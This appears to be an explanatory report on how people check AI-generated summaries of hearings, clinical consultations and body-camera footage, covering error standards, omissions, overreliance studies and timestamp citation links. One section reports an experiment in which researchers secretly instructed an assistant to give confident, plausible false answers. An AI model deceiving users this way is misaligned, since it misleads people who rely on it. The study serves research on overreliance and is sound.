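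| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the same model and evidence, changing the instruction from strict to lenient raised the share of candidate errors verified from 9.3% to 79.0%. The choice of model had a much smaller effect. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 verified about twice as many candidates as Claude Opus 5, and the three judges in the YouTube audit, who also shared one instruction, differed by a factor of two to three. The lenient review kept every error the strict panel had upheld and accepted others as well. It upheld 88.5% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, compared with 4.3% for the strict panel.

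If a summary of the hearing turns the fire chief's wish for a second access road into a demand, one reviewer might pass it as a paraphrase, while another would send it back. If six of the summary's 20 claims are loose in this way and one more is plainly false, the first reviewer reports an error rate of 5% and the second reports 35%, though both followed their instructions.

An error rate therefore means little without the standard used to count it. If a vendor advertises a summarizer as 95% accurate, the city needs to know whether the other 5% refers to claims or whole summaries, and what reviewers were told to overlook. Comparing products under one standard is safer, but the result still depends on which standard is used. In the census, the gap between the best and worst scribes in the share of candidates verified shrank from 4.5-fold to 1.2-fold under the lenient instruction, and two of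 the three scribes swapped ranks.

Fox and colleagues build commercial evaluation tools, so they stand to gain if buyers distrust error rates reported on their own. But they published their prompts and findings, so others can repeat the count. They also cite a study by a vendor's research team in which the rate of flagged content fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reasonable medical inferences were counted as supported.

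### How much summaries leave out

The standard for counting errors matters especially for omissions. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) had medical residents read scripted consultations aloud to two scribes and then look for errors in the draft notes. Errors were found in 70% of the notes, and omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five scribes and found that 76.3% of errors were omissions. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) used a general chatbot instead of a commercial scribe and found that 86.3% were. In the 2026 census, omissions were only 23.1% of the verified errors.

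The newer scribes did not necessarily leave out less. The discovery model proposed 1,284 omissions, more than any other named type of error, but the strict panel upheld 6.1% of them, compared with 24.6% of the reports of invented content and 32.2% of the reports of wrong doses or measurements. A reviewer can look up whether a dose is wrong, but whether a missing detail belonged in the note is often arguable, and these reviewers were told to reject anything arguable. A model re-examined 40 of the rejected omissions and classed 26 as unimportant or not required in that kind of note. In another ten cases, the detail appeared elsewhere in the note.

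The earlier audits may have had the opposite bias. Anderson and colleagues, like Kernberg and colleagues, graded notes against lists of key items the notes should contain. This method makes every missing item easy to count, but an invented detail that matches nothing on the list may go uncounted.

The share of errors that are omissions also depends on how many other errors there are. Results are closer for the share of notes with an omission, which doesn't depend on the number of other errors. The census found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), by Taylor, Jost and colleagues, physicians rated 356 AI drafts of their own notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%. The methods were so different that the agreement could be a coincidence.

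Longer sources seem to produce more omissions. When Kim and colleagues had readers check AI summaries of novels, the readers reported omissions in 52% to 84.6% of the summaries, depending on the model. Between a third and two thirds of the summaries lacked key events. These figures are probably too low, because the readers commented freely and did not try to list everything that was missing. Readers judged about 90% of the claims by Claude 3 Opus to be faithful, the best result of any model, yet 52% of its summaries left out something important. At least a fifth of its summaries also overemphasized the end of the book. These models are from early 2024, and results for novels may not apply to hearings. But if a current model also overemphasized the end of a hearing, its summary would be more likely to include the final vote than something a resident said in the first half hour.

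Some omissions occur because the system never received the information. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) tested a scribe that received video as well as sound from simulated interviews about patients' medicines. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, and only ten of these errors were omissions. A model that summarizes the hearing from its soundtrack cannot include a distance that appears only on the developer's site plan.

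Summaries written by people leave things out too. In a companion paper to the census, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had models compare 98 reference notes by clinicians with the transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed materially from its transcript, and in the British notes 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. A summary has to leave out most of its source, so a missing fact is an error only if it mattered.

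### Why omissions cost more to find

The reporter often needs only one passage to reject a false claim. If the claim is that the commission voted 4 to 3 to approve the plant, she plays the vote and hears that it voted to postpone. An invented detail such as "forty residents" takes longer to reject, but she still knows from the claim what to look for.

When a summary omits something, such as the commissioner's disclosure about her brother's land, it gives the reporter nothing to look for. If the reporter already suspects a conflict of interest, she can search the transcript for "brother", and one hit is enough to show that the summary left something out. If the search finds nothing, the disclosure may still be in the recording, because the commissioner may have said "a member of my family" or the speech recognition may have got the word wrong. To rule out an important omission, the reporter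 has to go through the whole recording.

She also has to judge whether the summary left out anything important. At 25 words per statement, the hearing's 27,000 words contain more than 1,000 statements, of which the summary reports 20. Nearly all the others were rightly left out, but she has to recognize the few that should have been included. People often disagree about which ones those are. Hoeben-Kuil and colleagues' annotators had especially high disagreement about whether a summary was complete, partly because legal experts can differ on which facts are relevant.

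Models also disagree about which details are important. In the companion paper, Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same medical details, and the models' agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.18). Another pair of models, given a written guide to what counts as critical, reached a kappa of 0.66 on a larger set of details. A newspaper could write a similar guide for hearings. Its reviewers would then agree more often, but they would still have to go through the recording.

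In the census, the clinician from outside the study judged 16 reported errors in 44 minutes, with a median of two minutes each. Reports that the clinician could settle from the note and a quoted passage took less than 90 seconds each. The slowest report, which concerned a missing diagnosis, required reading the whole transcript and took 13.9 minutes. This is a single case, but the report had already pointed out what was missing, so someone who had to discover the omission first would need at least as long.

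Better search tools can cut the time a reporter needs to find and view the passages behind all 20 claims from 100 minutes toward 25. Checking for omissions still takes 120 minutes, because the reporter doesn't know what to search for and has to play the whole hearing.

Each team that counted omissions also needed someone or something to cover the whole source. Biro and colleagues used residents who had just read the scripts aloud. Anderson and colleagues used lists that experts had drawn up from the recordings, and Kim and colleagues hired people who had already read the books. Fox and colleagues used a model, which can go through a transcript 12 times cheaply, but its importance filter discarded more than half of its candidates and nobody checked the discarded ones.

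People who were present at a recorded event may still miss what its summary leaves out. Biro and colleagues argue that doctors find omissions harder to spot than additions because they must recall what is missing, whereas they only have to recognize that an addition is wrong. This is plausible, and it would also apply to the commission's clerk. However, the companion paper cites a separate experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other objective errors. If that result holds up, people are not especially bad at noticing omissions, and the reporter's main difficulty is that she was not at the hearing.

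She can reduce the work by deciding in advance what a story about a planning hearing needs: the votes, any sums of money, the conditions the developer accepted, and conflicts of interest. She can then search the transcript for each of these and check the summary against what she finds. This might take 20 minutes instead of 120, and she would probably find the brother's land, but she would miss anything she had not thought to list, such as a remark by the fire chief that his department has no equipment for battery fires.

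## Whether readers go back to the recording

The reporter could also skip the checking and simply rely on the summary. Whether that is a mistake depends on how likely a claim is to be wrong (*p*), how large a loss she avoids by catching the error (*L*) and what the check costs (*c*). It also depends on her reviewer sensitivity (*s*), which is the probability that she recognizes a wrong claim as wrong when she examines it. Checking a claim pays when

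*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check takes two minutes and her time is worth $30 an hour, so each check costs $1. If 5% of claims are wrong and she recognizes 80% of the wrong ones, *p* × *s* is 0.04, and checking is worthwhile only if a wrong claim would cost her more than $25. Printing the wrong result of the vote would cost a reporter far more than that. But for a resident who reads the same summary out of curiosity, the embarrassment of repeating a false claim to a neighbor might be equivalent to losing only $2. Checking all 20 claims would cost the resident $20 and avoid an expected loss of $1.60, so it is reasonable to check none of them.

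The $25 threshold rises when evidence is hard to find. If locating a passage takes four minutes, the whole check takes about 5.5 minutes and costs $2.75, which is worthwhile only when the potential loss is above $69. The threshold also rises as models improve. With two-minute checks and an error rate of 0.5%, it is $250. More accurate summaries therefore give readers less reason to check, and the remaining errors are more likely to go unnoticed.

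The calculation is different for an organization. Suppose a city relies on 5,000 summaries a year, each with 20 claims, and 5,000 of these 100,000 claims are wrong. One wrong claim in a thousand leads to a legal dispute that costs the city $50,000, and the rest do no harm. The average loss per wrong claim is $50, and each $1 check prevents an average of $2 in losses. Checking every claim would cost $100,000 and prevent four of the five disputes expected each year, avoiding $200,000 in losses.

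A city employee who reads one summary a week would see about 52 wrong claims a year, but one would cause a dispute only about once every 19 years, so the employee would conclude from experience that checking is a waste of time. The employee would also be checking to prevent disputes that the city, not the employee, pays for. If 30 people rely on the same summary, one person's check protects all of them, but the benefit to any one of them may not justify the effort.

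The rule does not cover omissions or the consequences of rejecting correct claims. It also requires an estimate of *p*, which a reader who has never checked a summary can only guess.

### Experiments on the effort of checking

Researchers call it overreliance when people accept an AI's wrong output even though they could have checked it. Earlier studies mostly found that people overrely just as much when the AI explains its answer. Some researchers blamed mental shortcuts or misplaced trust. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed instead that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. On this view, the explanations in earlier studies didn't reduce overreliance because checking them took about as much work as doing the task without the AI.

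In five online experiments, 731 people had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced the path could catch the error.

The highlighted path did not reduce overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 squares. It also made no difference at 25 by 25, although the researchers had predicted it would. At 50 by 50, where the maze was hard to solve alone, participants who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other experiments, overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow and when a correct answer earned more money.

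This fits the decision rule, since participants checked more when checking took less effort or the reward was larger. It also suggests that help with finding evidence matters most for long recordings, where searching unaided takes the most effort. But a reporter who finds the relevant passage in a hearing still has to judge how fully it supports the claim, which is harder than seeing that a path goes through a wall. The participants had also practiced with the AI and learned which of its answers were wrong, which readers of summaries seldom do.

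### An assistant that began to give false answers

Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) studied checking with actual videos in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*. Their 917 participants, recruited online in the US and UK, answered 8,253 questions. Each participant completed three rounds in random order, on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the history of the Olympics and the loss of the Titan submersible. Each round had three videos and three questions, such as how long after opening time the robbery took place, and each answer was in one of the videos. Half of the design used short videos of about a minute or less, and the other half used "long" videos of one to five minutes.

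A control group had only the videos. A second group could also question an AI assistant, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had processed the videos. A third group had the same assistant for two rounds, but in the last round the researchers secretly instructed it to give plausible false answers. They told it to sound confident, refer to real moments in the videos and change details such as numbers, names or the order of events. About nine in ten of its answers in that round were wrong.

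The researchers used viewing records to check whether each participant had watched more than half of the passage containing the answer. In the control group, participants with long videos answered 86% of questions correctly when they had watched the passage and about 50% when they had not. With the helpful assistant, the figures were 93% and 85%. For short videos, skipping the passage lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points in the control group and by 5 with the helpful assistant.

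People who skipped the passage and had a helpful assistant were therefore about as accurate on long videos as people who watched the passage without an assistant. Access to the assistant also cut the time spent on long videos, relative to the control group, by 17% in the first round, 30% in the second and 37% in the third. For short videos the savings were 8%, 17% and 15%. By the decision rule, relying on this assistant was sensible as long as it stayed helpful.

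When the assistant began to give false answers, accuracy among participants who had not watched the passage fell to around 20%. Those who had watched it did much better, scoring 5 points below the control group on long videos and 9 points below on short ones. The assistant no longer saved any time on short videos, but it saved 24% on long ones. Møller and colleagues think that some participants became suspicious and spent time checking.

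The viewing records support this, but only for a minority of answers. The shares below are of all answers in the last round.

| Assistant and videos | Asked the AI, opened no video | Asked the AI, then watched the passage | Asked the AI, then opened the video but missed the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, short | 42.3% | 7.9% | 1.3% |
| Deceptive, short | 39.7% | 15.7% | 2.2% |
| Helpful, long | 58.8% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
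| Deceptive, long | 51.3% | 13.8% | 4.9% |

For short videos, participants with the deceptive assistant checked 15.7% of answers against the passage, about twice the 7.9% checked by those with the helpful one. The deceptive group had checked 7.3% and 8.8% in the earlier rounds, so the false answers probably caused the rise. The evidence is weaker for long videos. The deceptive group checked 13.8% of answers in the last round and the helpful group checked 9.9%, but the deceptive group had already checked 13.3% in the first round, when its assistant was still helpful.

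These shares include answers from people who never consulted the assistant or who watched the video first. When participants consulted the assistant first, they then watched the passage for 27% of answers with the deceptive assistant and short videos, and for 20% with long ones. With the helpful assistant, the figures were 15% for short videos and 14% for long ones.

Some participants tried to check the assistant's answer but missed the evidence. In the deceptive group, there were 84 cases where participants opened a long video after asking the assistant, and in 22 of them they did not watch the passage that held the answer. For short videos, they missed the passage in 10 of 81 cases. The numbers are small, but they fit the earlier finding that much of the work is locating the passage.

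Reliance on the assistant also grew during the study, which took only about 20 minutes. In the group whose assistant stayed helpful, the share of long-video answers based on the AI alone rose from 37% in the first round to 59% in the third. Participants' confidence did not reflect the errors, and averaged about 4.5 out of 5 in every condition. It was slightly lower when people had not watched the passage, but hardly differed between those with a helpful assistant, a deceptive one or none. Asking participants how sure they were would therefore have given an editor little help in deciding which answers to check.

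The researchers assigned the assistants at random, but participants chose whether to watch. Careful people may watch more and answer better, so the gap between those who watched and those who did not may overstate the effect of watching. In the control group, people who had not watched the passage got about half of the long-video questions right. They may have already known some of the answers or seen part of the passage. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have broken the rules by using other AI tools.

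The "long" videos were much shorter than a public hearing. The longest ran 3 minutes 37 seconds, and the three long videos in a round together took about seven to ten minutes to watch. Participants had up to 15 minutes per round, so they could have watched everything. The stakes were low, and participants had come to trust the assistant over two rounds before it began to mislead them. A reporter with her name on the story would have more reason to check, but each check would take her longer with a three-hour video.

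The assistant was also wrong more often in the experiment than in ordinary use. When nine answers in ten are false, catching one gives a participant good reason to doubt the others. If a summary of a hearing has one false claim among 20, a reporter may check several correct ones first and become more confident in the rest. Møller and colleagues did not test error rates this low.

### What people do when they check

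Some people do check carefully when checking is their task. Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, gave 22 people a browser extension for checking an article's statistical claims against the underlying dataset. Participants could ask for an automatic verdict, question a chatbot, search the data table or draw a chart. Some started with the AI and confirmed its result by hand, some checked by hand first and then used the AI, and others used both together. Participants relied mainly on charts to check the AI's conclusions.

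Participants' trust grew when several tools agreed and fell when the AI gave inconsistent results. Trusting agreement is sensible if the tools make different errors, but tools that share a faulty transcript will repeat its errors. The study also used text and data, and the researchers had asked participants to check, so it offers little evidence on how often people check unprompted.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, studied people who had work to do besides checking quotes. They gave 26 creative professionals, including journalists, filmmakers and script consultants, 20 minutes to develop climate stories with an AI assistant that quoted research documents. Everyone worked once with plain quotes and once with quotes underlined in color. Green meant that software had found a close match for the quote in the source, yellow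 a partial match and red a weak one. A numbered badge opened the source document in both versions, and in the colored version clicking on a quote also opened the exact passage.

Participants moved the mouse over citations about 21 times on average with the underlines and 3.5 times without them. With the underlines, 95% of the movements were over the underlines themselves, which the plain version did not have, so the difference does not show a sixfold rise in checking. Total movements over the badges fell from about 90 to 30. Participants opened an average of 2.6 sources with the underlines and 1.8 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of participants who opened any source rose from 11 to 17.

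The colors drew participants' attention to quotes that needed checking. Participants hovered over each low-confidence quote almost four times as often as over each high-confidence one. Xu and colleagues reviewed all 84 yellow and red quotes and found that 79 were faulty, including 37 that the model had invented. They did not review the roughly 1,250 green quotes, so the number of errors among those is unknown.

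Trust in the assistant also rose, from 4.6 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. Some of this extra trust may be justified, since the underlines marked many bad quotes. But a green underline only meant that the quoted words were in the document. If a summary of the hearing quoted the lawyer's "yes, we'd accept that" as consent to the wrong condition, the quote would be underlined in green even though the claim was false. Several participants said they would have read the sources or checked facts elsewhere if they had had more than twenty minutes, but newspaper deadlines are also short.

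### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Police officers in the US now routinely approve AI-written accounts of recorded events. Axon, which sells police body cameras, offers a tool called Draft One that transcribes a camera's audio and writes the narrative of a police report. Hundreds of departments use it (Fradella and White, 2026, *AI is writing police reports*). Because the officer was at the scene, he or she can, like the commission's clerk, check much of the draft from memory.

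However, officers have little incentive to check a report against the footage. Checking takes their time, while much of the harm from an error falls on someone else, who may be charged because of it. Fradella and White point out that reports guide charges and plea negotiations, and that nearly all criminal convictions come from guilty pleas. Few cases therefore reach trial, where a defense lawyer could compare the report with the footage in front of a judge.

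In one reported example from Australia, an officer caught an error while testing Draft One on a past case. Draft One had written that a person with a hidden gun had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the body-camera footage the woman said there had been no threats. The example shows that replaying footage can expose an error, but it is not evidence that officers replay footage in their daily work.

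*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of the tool, a randomized trial with 85 patrol officers in a medium-sized department. The AI did not make report writing faster. Officers may have saved time on typing but spent it correcting the drafts. Ian Adams, who led the study, told the public broadcaster KQED that he could not yet say why there was no saving, and he warned against reading too much into one outcome at one agency. The result therefore doesn't show how carefully the officers reviewed the drafts.

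Ordinary records do not show whether readers go back to the recording either. The digital rights group EFF, which opposes AI-written police reports, examined public records and Axon's manuals in 2025. It found that Draft One did not keep its original draft. The officer edited the text, signed a statement that they had reviewed it, and then copied it into the report. The draft disappeared when the officer closed the window, so a supervisor could not tell how much the officer had changed, if anything. An Axon product manager had explained that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers and prosecutors.

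The available logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement. A separate activity log recorded when an officer opened a piece of evidence, such as a video, but not whether the officer compared it with the draft. Some departments could not list the reports that the tool had helped write. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure in the text of these reports, so it could find them with a keyword search, which returned more than 3,000 from about four months.

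Axon has built in safeguards meant to stop officers from submitting drafts they have not read, but EFF found that the company had told one department about a bug that let officers get around these safeguards at least three times. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a stricter system, in which officers must edit certain statements before they can continue. This gives them a reason to read the draft, but they can edit a sentence without playing the footage, and a forced edit to a correct sentence may make it worse.

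The 2026 version of California Penal Code section 13663 requires an agency to keep the AI's first draft of a report for as long as it keeps the final report. The agency must also keep a record of who used the AI and which video and audio footage went into the report. The report must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the officer must sign a statement that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct. The law does not require officers to replay the footage or agencies to record whether they did.

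A supervisor can see what the officer changed by comparing the first draft with the final report. An unchanged sentence is harder to interpret, because the officer may have checked it and found it correct, or may never have read it. Someone has to compare the drafts with the footage to tell these cases apart. If an auditor does this for 200 reports and finds 40 errors in the first drafts, 30 of which are still in the signed versions, then the officers corrected a quarter of the errors.

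If each incident has half an hour of footage, that audit takes at least 100 hours. About three quarters of US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists in *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, and most have nobody on staff with the expertise to evaluate such tools. Larger departments don't always evaluate them either. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) cites a different system for analyzing body-camera audio that two US departments used routinely without anyone assessing its accuracy.

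## Links from a summary to the moment in the recording

Officers, reporters and editors would have less reason to skip the recording if one click took them to the right part of it. A timestamp citation is a link from a claim to the moment in the recording or transcript that supposedly supports it. In the hearing summary, the claim about the fire chief might end with "0:47:10", and clicking it would start the video where the chief begins to talk about access roads. The link can save the reporter from searching for the passage, but she still needs time to watch and judge it.

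### How software makes a link

A link starts from a transcript with times and speaker labels. Software assigns each word in the transcript to the speaker whose turn overlaps it. *Large-Scale Qualitative Research with AI* (Lahlou, Caicedo and colleagues, 2026) describes unusually detailed transcripts from the Socioscope, a research project on food systems. They contain about 450,000 speech turns from 1,430 hours of recordings, or roughly one every 11 seconds. Each turn has its own identifier, a speaker label, the audio file name, start and end times to the thousandth of a second, and the words in the original language and in English.

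A language model then splits the summary into claims. "The developer offered $250,000 for road repairs and accepted limits on working hours" becomes two claims, because the evidence for them is in different parts of the hearing. The system matches each claim to a span of the transcript, often by cutting the transcript into short overlapping windows, ranking them by shared words and similar meaning, and having a model pick from the best few. The web page then links the claim to the start time of the chosen window, so clicking it opens the player there.

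The accuracy of a link depends partly on whether the model writes the time itself or picks a window of the transcript, whose start time software then looks up. *Topic-to-Timestamp Alignment by Constrained Evidence Selection* (Yılbırt, Litvak and Färber, 2026) compared the two methods on transcripts of municipal meetings, using Mistral 7B, a small open model. Given the same windows, the model missed by an average of 1,049 seconds when it wrote the time and 761 seconds when it picked a window. A model that writes times can produce one that looks plausible but has no basis in the transcript.

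A link can open at the wrong moment even when the original match was correct. If the city trims ten minutes of an empty chamber from the start of its video after the software has made the links, every link opens ten minutes too late. The Socioscope's rule that nobody may alter an original file prevents this.

### Links made during writing and links added afterwards

Some systems make the links while they write the summary. In OpenAI's design, for example, the model has to give a segment identifier for every item. Other systems search the source for passages that match a finished summary. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, compared the two approaches on summaries of news articles.

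In Guan's system, a model first lists the claims in each article and copies the exact words that support each one. Ordinary software then finds those words in the article, since language models are unreliable at counting positions. A model writes the summary from a selection of these claims and has to end every sentence with the identifiers of the claims it used. A stored table connects each identifier to a passage, so every sentence links to the articles.

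For comparison, Guan had the model write without identifiers and then used software to search for the supporting claims. The citations were slightly less precise, at 79% compared with 84% when the model wrote with identifiers, as judged by a separate model that checked whether they supported their sentences. But 11% of the sentences had no link, a rate that would leave about two of the reporter's 20 claims without one. The other sentences linked to fewer passages, because the search tended to return only the best match.

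If the summary contains an invented noise limit, a strict matching program leaves it unlinked, which warns the reporter to check it first. But a missing link doesn't prove that the model invented the figure. The model in Guan's comparison was working from real passages, and the search still failed to find some of them. A lenient program is more dangerous, because it may link the invented figure to the most similar passage, such as the resident's complaint about noise.

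Creating links as the summary is written guarantees that each sentence has one, but the linked passage may not support the sentence. Guan notes, among other causes, that the model may misread the passage, or that the copied words may occur more than once and the software may pick the wrong occurrence. Someone might say "I move to postpone" three times in one hearing, about three different projects.

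The length of the cited passage may matter more to the person checking than when the system made the link. Guan had three annotators judge 255 claims from each of three systems. They took 31 seconds per claim with coarse citations, 14 seconds with an earlier system that cited parts of sentences, and 9 seconds with Guan's system, which cited even shorter passages. Guan's system costs about eight times as much to run as a single request to a model and adds 65 seconds of computing time per summary. It saves 22 seconds per claim compared with coarse citations, so it makes up for the added computing time once a reader has checked three claims.

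These were news articles, which the annotators could read at a glance. Guan's citations averaged 22 tokens, or about 17 words, which take seven seconds to say. The reporter could quickly play that much of the hearing for each claim, but she would often need to hear more to understand what the speaker meant.

### Links to the transcript and links to the recording

Many meeting products link only to the transcript. Google (2025) announced in February that AI notes in Google Meet, its video-call service, would include timestamps that open the transcript at that point, not the recording. Summaries in Otter.ai, another meeting service, also link to the transcript, according to *MeetMap* (2025). By contrast, citymeetings.nyc puts the video clip next to each summary.

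Reading the transcript of a minute of speech takes about 36 seconds, so the reporter could read the passages for all 20 claims in 12 minutes instead of listening to them in 20. But if the transcript has the developer's offer wrong, the link takes her to the same wrong figure she saw in the summary, which makes it look confirmed.

The Socioscope team links its transcripts to the original audio and reports that researchers have used these links "more than expected" to check nuances that the translation loses. They have also found speech that the software assigned to the wrong person because the interviewer and the interviewee had similar voices. Such an error could seriously distort an analysis by treating the interviewer's suggestion as the interviewee's opinion. Lahlou and colleagues say that these errors are becoming rarer as transcription improves, but they base their account on experience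 and did not count the errors or the clicks.

The reporter would also need the audio if the transcript attributed the lawyer's concession to a commissioner. A player that opens next to the transcript lets her read most passages and play only those that depend on a name, a number, a "not" or who is speaking. If eight of the 20 claims depend on such details, she needs about 15 minutes to read and listen.

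### Where links fail

Some links open at the wrong moment. Yılbırt and colleagues tested their systems on 420 topics from 200 municipal meetings, comparing each link with the topic's correct start time. Their best system, which used GPT-5.4, came within 30 seconds of the correct time for only 34.3% of topics. Its average error was 743 seconds, more than 12 minutes, and one error in 20 was larger than about 53 minutes. For half of the topics, none of the five highest-ranked windows contained the right moment, so the model could not have picked it.

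Links from a summary should be more accurate than this, because a claim such as "the commission voted 4 to 3 to postpone" has more detail to match than the short topic headings did, and a system that makes links while writing already has the passage. Discussions also often drift into a topic gradually, so a link that opens a minute from the official start may still be useful. In addition, one person set all the start times. Even so, the result suggests that a reporter should expect some links to a long public meeting to be badly wrong.

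A link may also lead to only part of the evidence. If the link for the lawyer's concession on working hours opens at "fine", the reporter hears him agree but not what he agreed to, because the question came four minutes earlier. Several links for one claim would help. In Guan's tests, the system found 64% of the sources for statements that rested on two or more articles, compared with 38% for an earlier method. The articles were separate documents, and connecting two distant remarks in one conversation may be harder.

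Missing context is harder to notice, because the passage can seem to confirm the claim. Suppose the developer offers $250,000 and adds 90 seconds later that the amount depends on a traffic study. The reporter clicks the link, hears the offer and stops. She is now more confident in a claim that is overstated.

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes BLIP, a tool that illustrates this trade-off between short evidence and context. BLIP looks for a small set of sentences from which the model gives the same answer as it gave from the whole document. It removes sentences until removing any one more would change the answer. In one police record, what remained was little more than "Involved officer: reporting officer" and a name, and readers could not tell whether that officer had used force.

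A sentence in the source can also contain the right answer without supporting it. A model asked when a scientific paper appeared may take the right year from a reference-list entry for a different paper. At the hearing, the chair might mention that last month's vote on a gas station was also 4 to 3. A link to that remark would match the numbers in the claim but would not be evidence for it. Lin and colleagues conclude that only a person can ultimately tell such passages from real support.

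Evidence that appears only on screen needs a link to the picture. *Question Answering for Diagram-Rich Technical Meeting Videos* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes technical meetings at Ciena, a telecommunications equipment company. The meetings last 45 to 90 minutes, and 24% of the video frames contain diagrams that can't be understood from the speech alone. The paper's system samples one frame per second and keeps each frame that differs enough from the last one kept. A model describes these frames, and the system stores each description with the times when the picture was on screen, so an answer can cite a diagram as well as a spoken sentence. A system that works from the transcript would, at best, link the distance between the plant and the nearest house to the developer saying "as you can see here".

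Claims about the whole recording have no single moment to link to. The summary could provide forty links for the claim that forty residents spoke against the plant, and the reporter could confirm that each one opens on a different opponent, but she still would not know whether a forty-first had spoken. The system has nothing to link to for a claim that nobody from the school district spoke.

The summary leaves out the commissioner's disclosure about her brother's land, so there is no claim to link to the recording. Some tools deal with omissions by starting from the source. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for asking a language model about research papers. The software extracts the papers' claims beforehand, selects those relevant to the user's question, and lists in red the ones that the answer left out. The user gets a short list, but a model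 decides which claims are on it.

In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead arrange source documents on a map by topic and place each summary sentence near the documents that support it. A group of documents with no sentence nearby may contain something missing from the summary. In their user study, participants made more accurate judgments with this map or a second spatial layout than with a plain list, mainly on questions about which documents were relevant.

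A similar display for the hearing could shade the parts of the timeline that the summary links to. If each of the 20 links covers a minute, at least 160 of the 180 minutes would stay unshaded. Most of what was said in those minutes did not belong in the summary, so the shading alone would not show the reporter where the disclosure is.

### What people did with links

The clearest evidence that links help comes from work on medical notes. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) put AI-written summaries next to the doctors' notes they described. Moving the mouse over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. GPT-4 wrote the summaries, split them into claims and matched the claims to passages in the notes.

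The researchers recruited 21 people, mostly from a council of patients and families, and 20 completed the study. Each answered four questions about notes whose summaries contained real errors by GPT-4, two with links and two without. With links, 28 of 40 answers were correct (70%), compared with 5 of 40 (12.5%) without. Participants were also faster with links, taking 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9. When experts had corrected the summaries beforehand, 90% of answers were correct with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

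Participants with and without links were about equally confident in their answers about faulty summaries. Those without links did not realize how often they were wrong, which fits what Møller and colleagues found with videos.

The improvement from 12.5% to 70% probably overstates how much links would help in ordinary reading. The researchers wrote the questions so that participants had to notice the conflict between summary and note, and an answer counted as correct only if it included every right option out of five. A reporter checking 20 claims gets no such hint about which one is wrong. The notes were also only about 300 words long, so participants without links had less than a page to search. Links could save more time with a three-hour hearing, but matching the summary to the recording would also be harder for the software.

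Clinicians also checked 159 links for ten notes and found that 129 were completely correct, 18 connected phrases with slightly different meanings, and 12 were wrong. One of the 18 linked "sore throat and cough" in the summary to "rhinopharyngitis" in the note, a condition that often but not always causes both. Most of the wrong links arose because the summary was wrong.

An expert took 10 to 25 minutes to validate one summary of about 150 words and its links. Reading the summary and the note once takes less than two minutes at 250 words a minute, so most of the time must have gone into comparing, judging and proposing corrections. Each note had about 16 links, which works out to between 38 and 94 seconds per link. A hospital or newspaper that wants to promise its links are right needs someone to do this work, and a reader who relies on unchecked links has to do some of it herself.

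Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that more detailed links can change people's opinions without changing their work. They asked 26 researchers and engineers at NASA to edit two AI-written drafts, each about 300 words long and covering four papers on Mars exploration. For one draft, participants could click on a sentence in the AI's answers to see the source text. For the other, they had PaperTrail, which matched individual claims to evidence and listed claims the AI had omitted.

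Average trust in the AI was 4.22 on a seven-point scale with ordinary links and 3.68 with PaperTrail. Participants edited about the same amount with both. On a scale where 1 means a participant changed nothing, the final texts scored 0.73 with ordinary links and 0.75 with PaperTrail. Participants found PaperTrail harder to use.

Time pressure probably explains part of this. The researchers suggested 20 minutes per task, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half of the participants mentioned the lack of time, and one said it made them depend on the AI more. The editing score counts changed words, not corrected errors, so a participant who checked every sentence and found nothing wrong would get the same score as one who checked nothing. Since both versions had links, the study can't show what happens when people have none.

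The BLIP study was smaller and measured people's opinions of the evidence. Eight participants looked at AI answers about police, legal, scientific and financial documents. They rated the usefulness of BLIP's evidence at 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary search method. They judged the amount of evidence exactly right in 82% of cases with BLIP, compared with 21% with the other method. When evidence was missing or poor, they often went back to keyword search, typically trying two searches and skimming 18 matches. Lin and colleagues did not measure whether participants caught more wrong answers.

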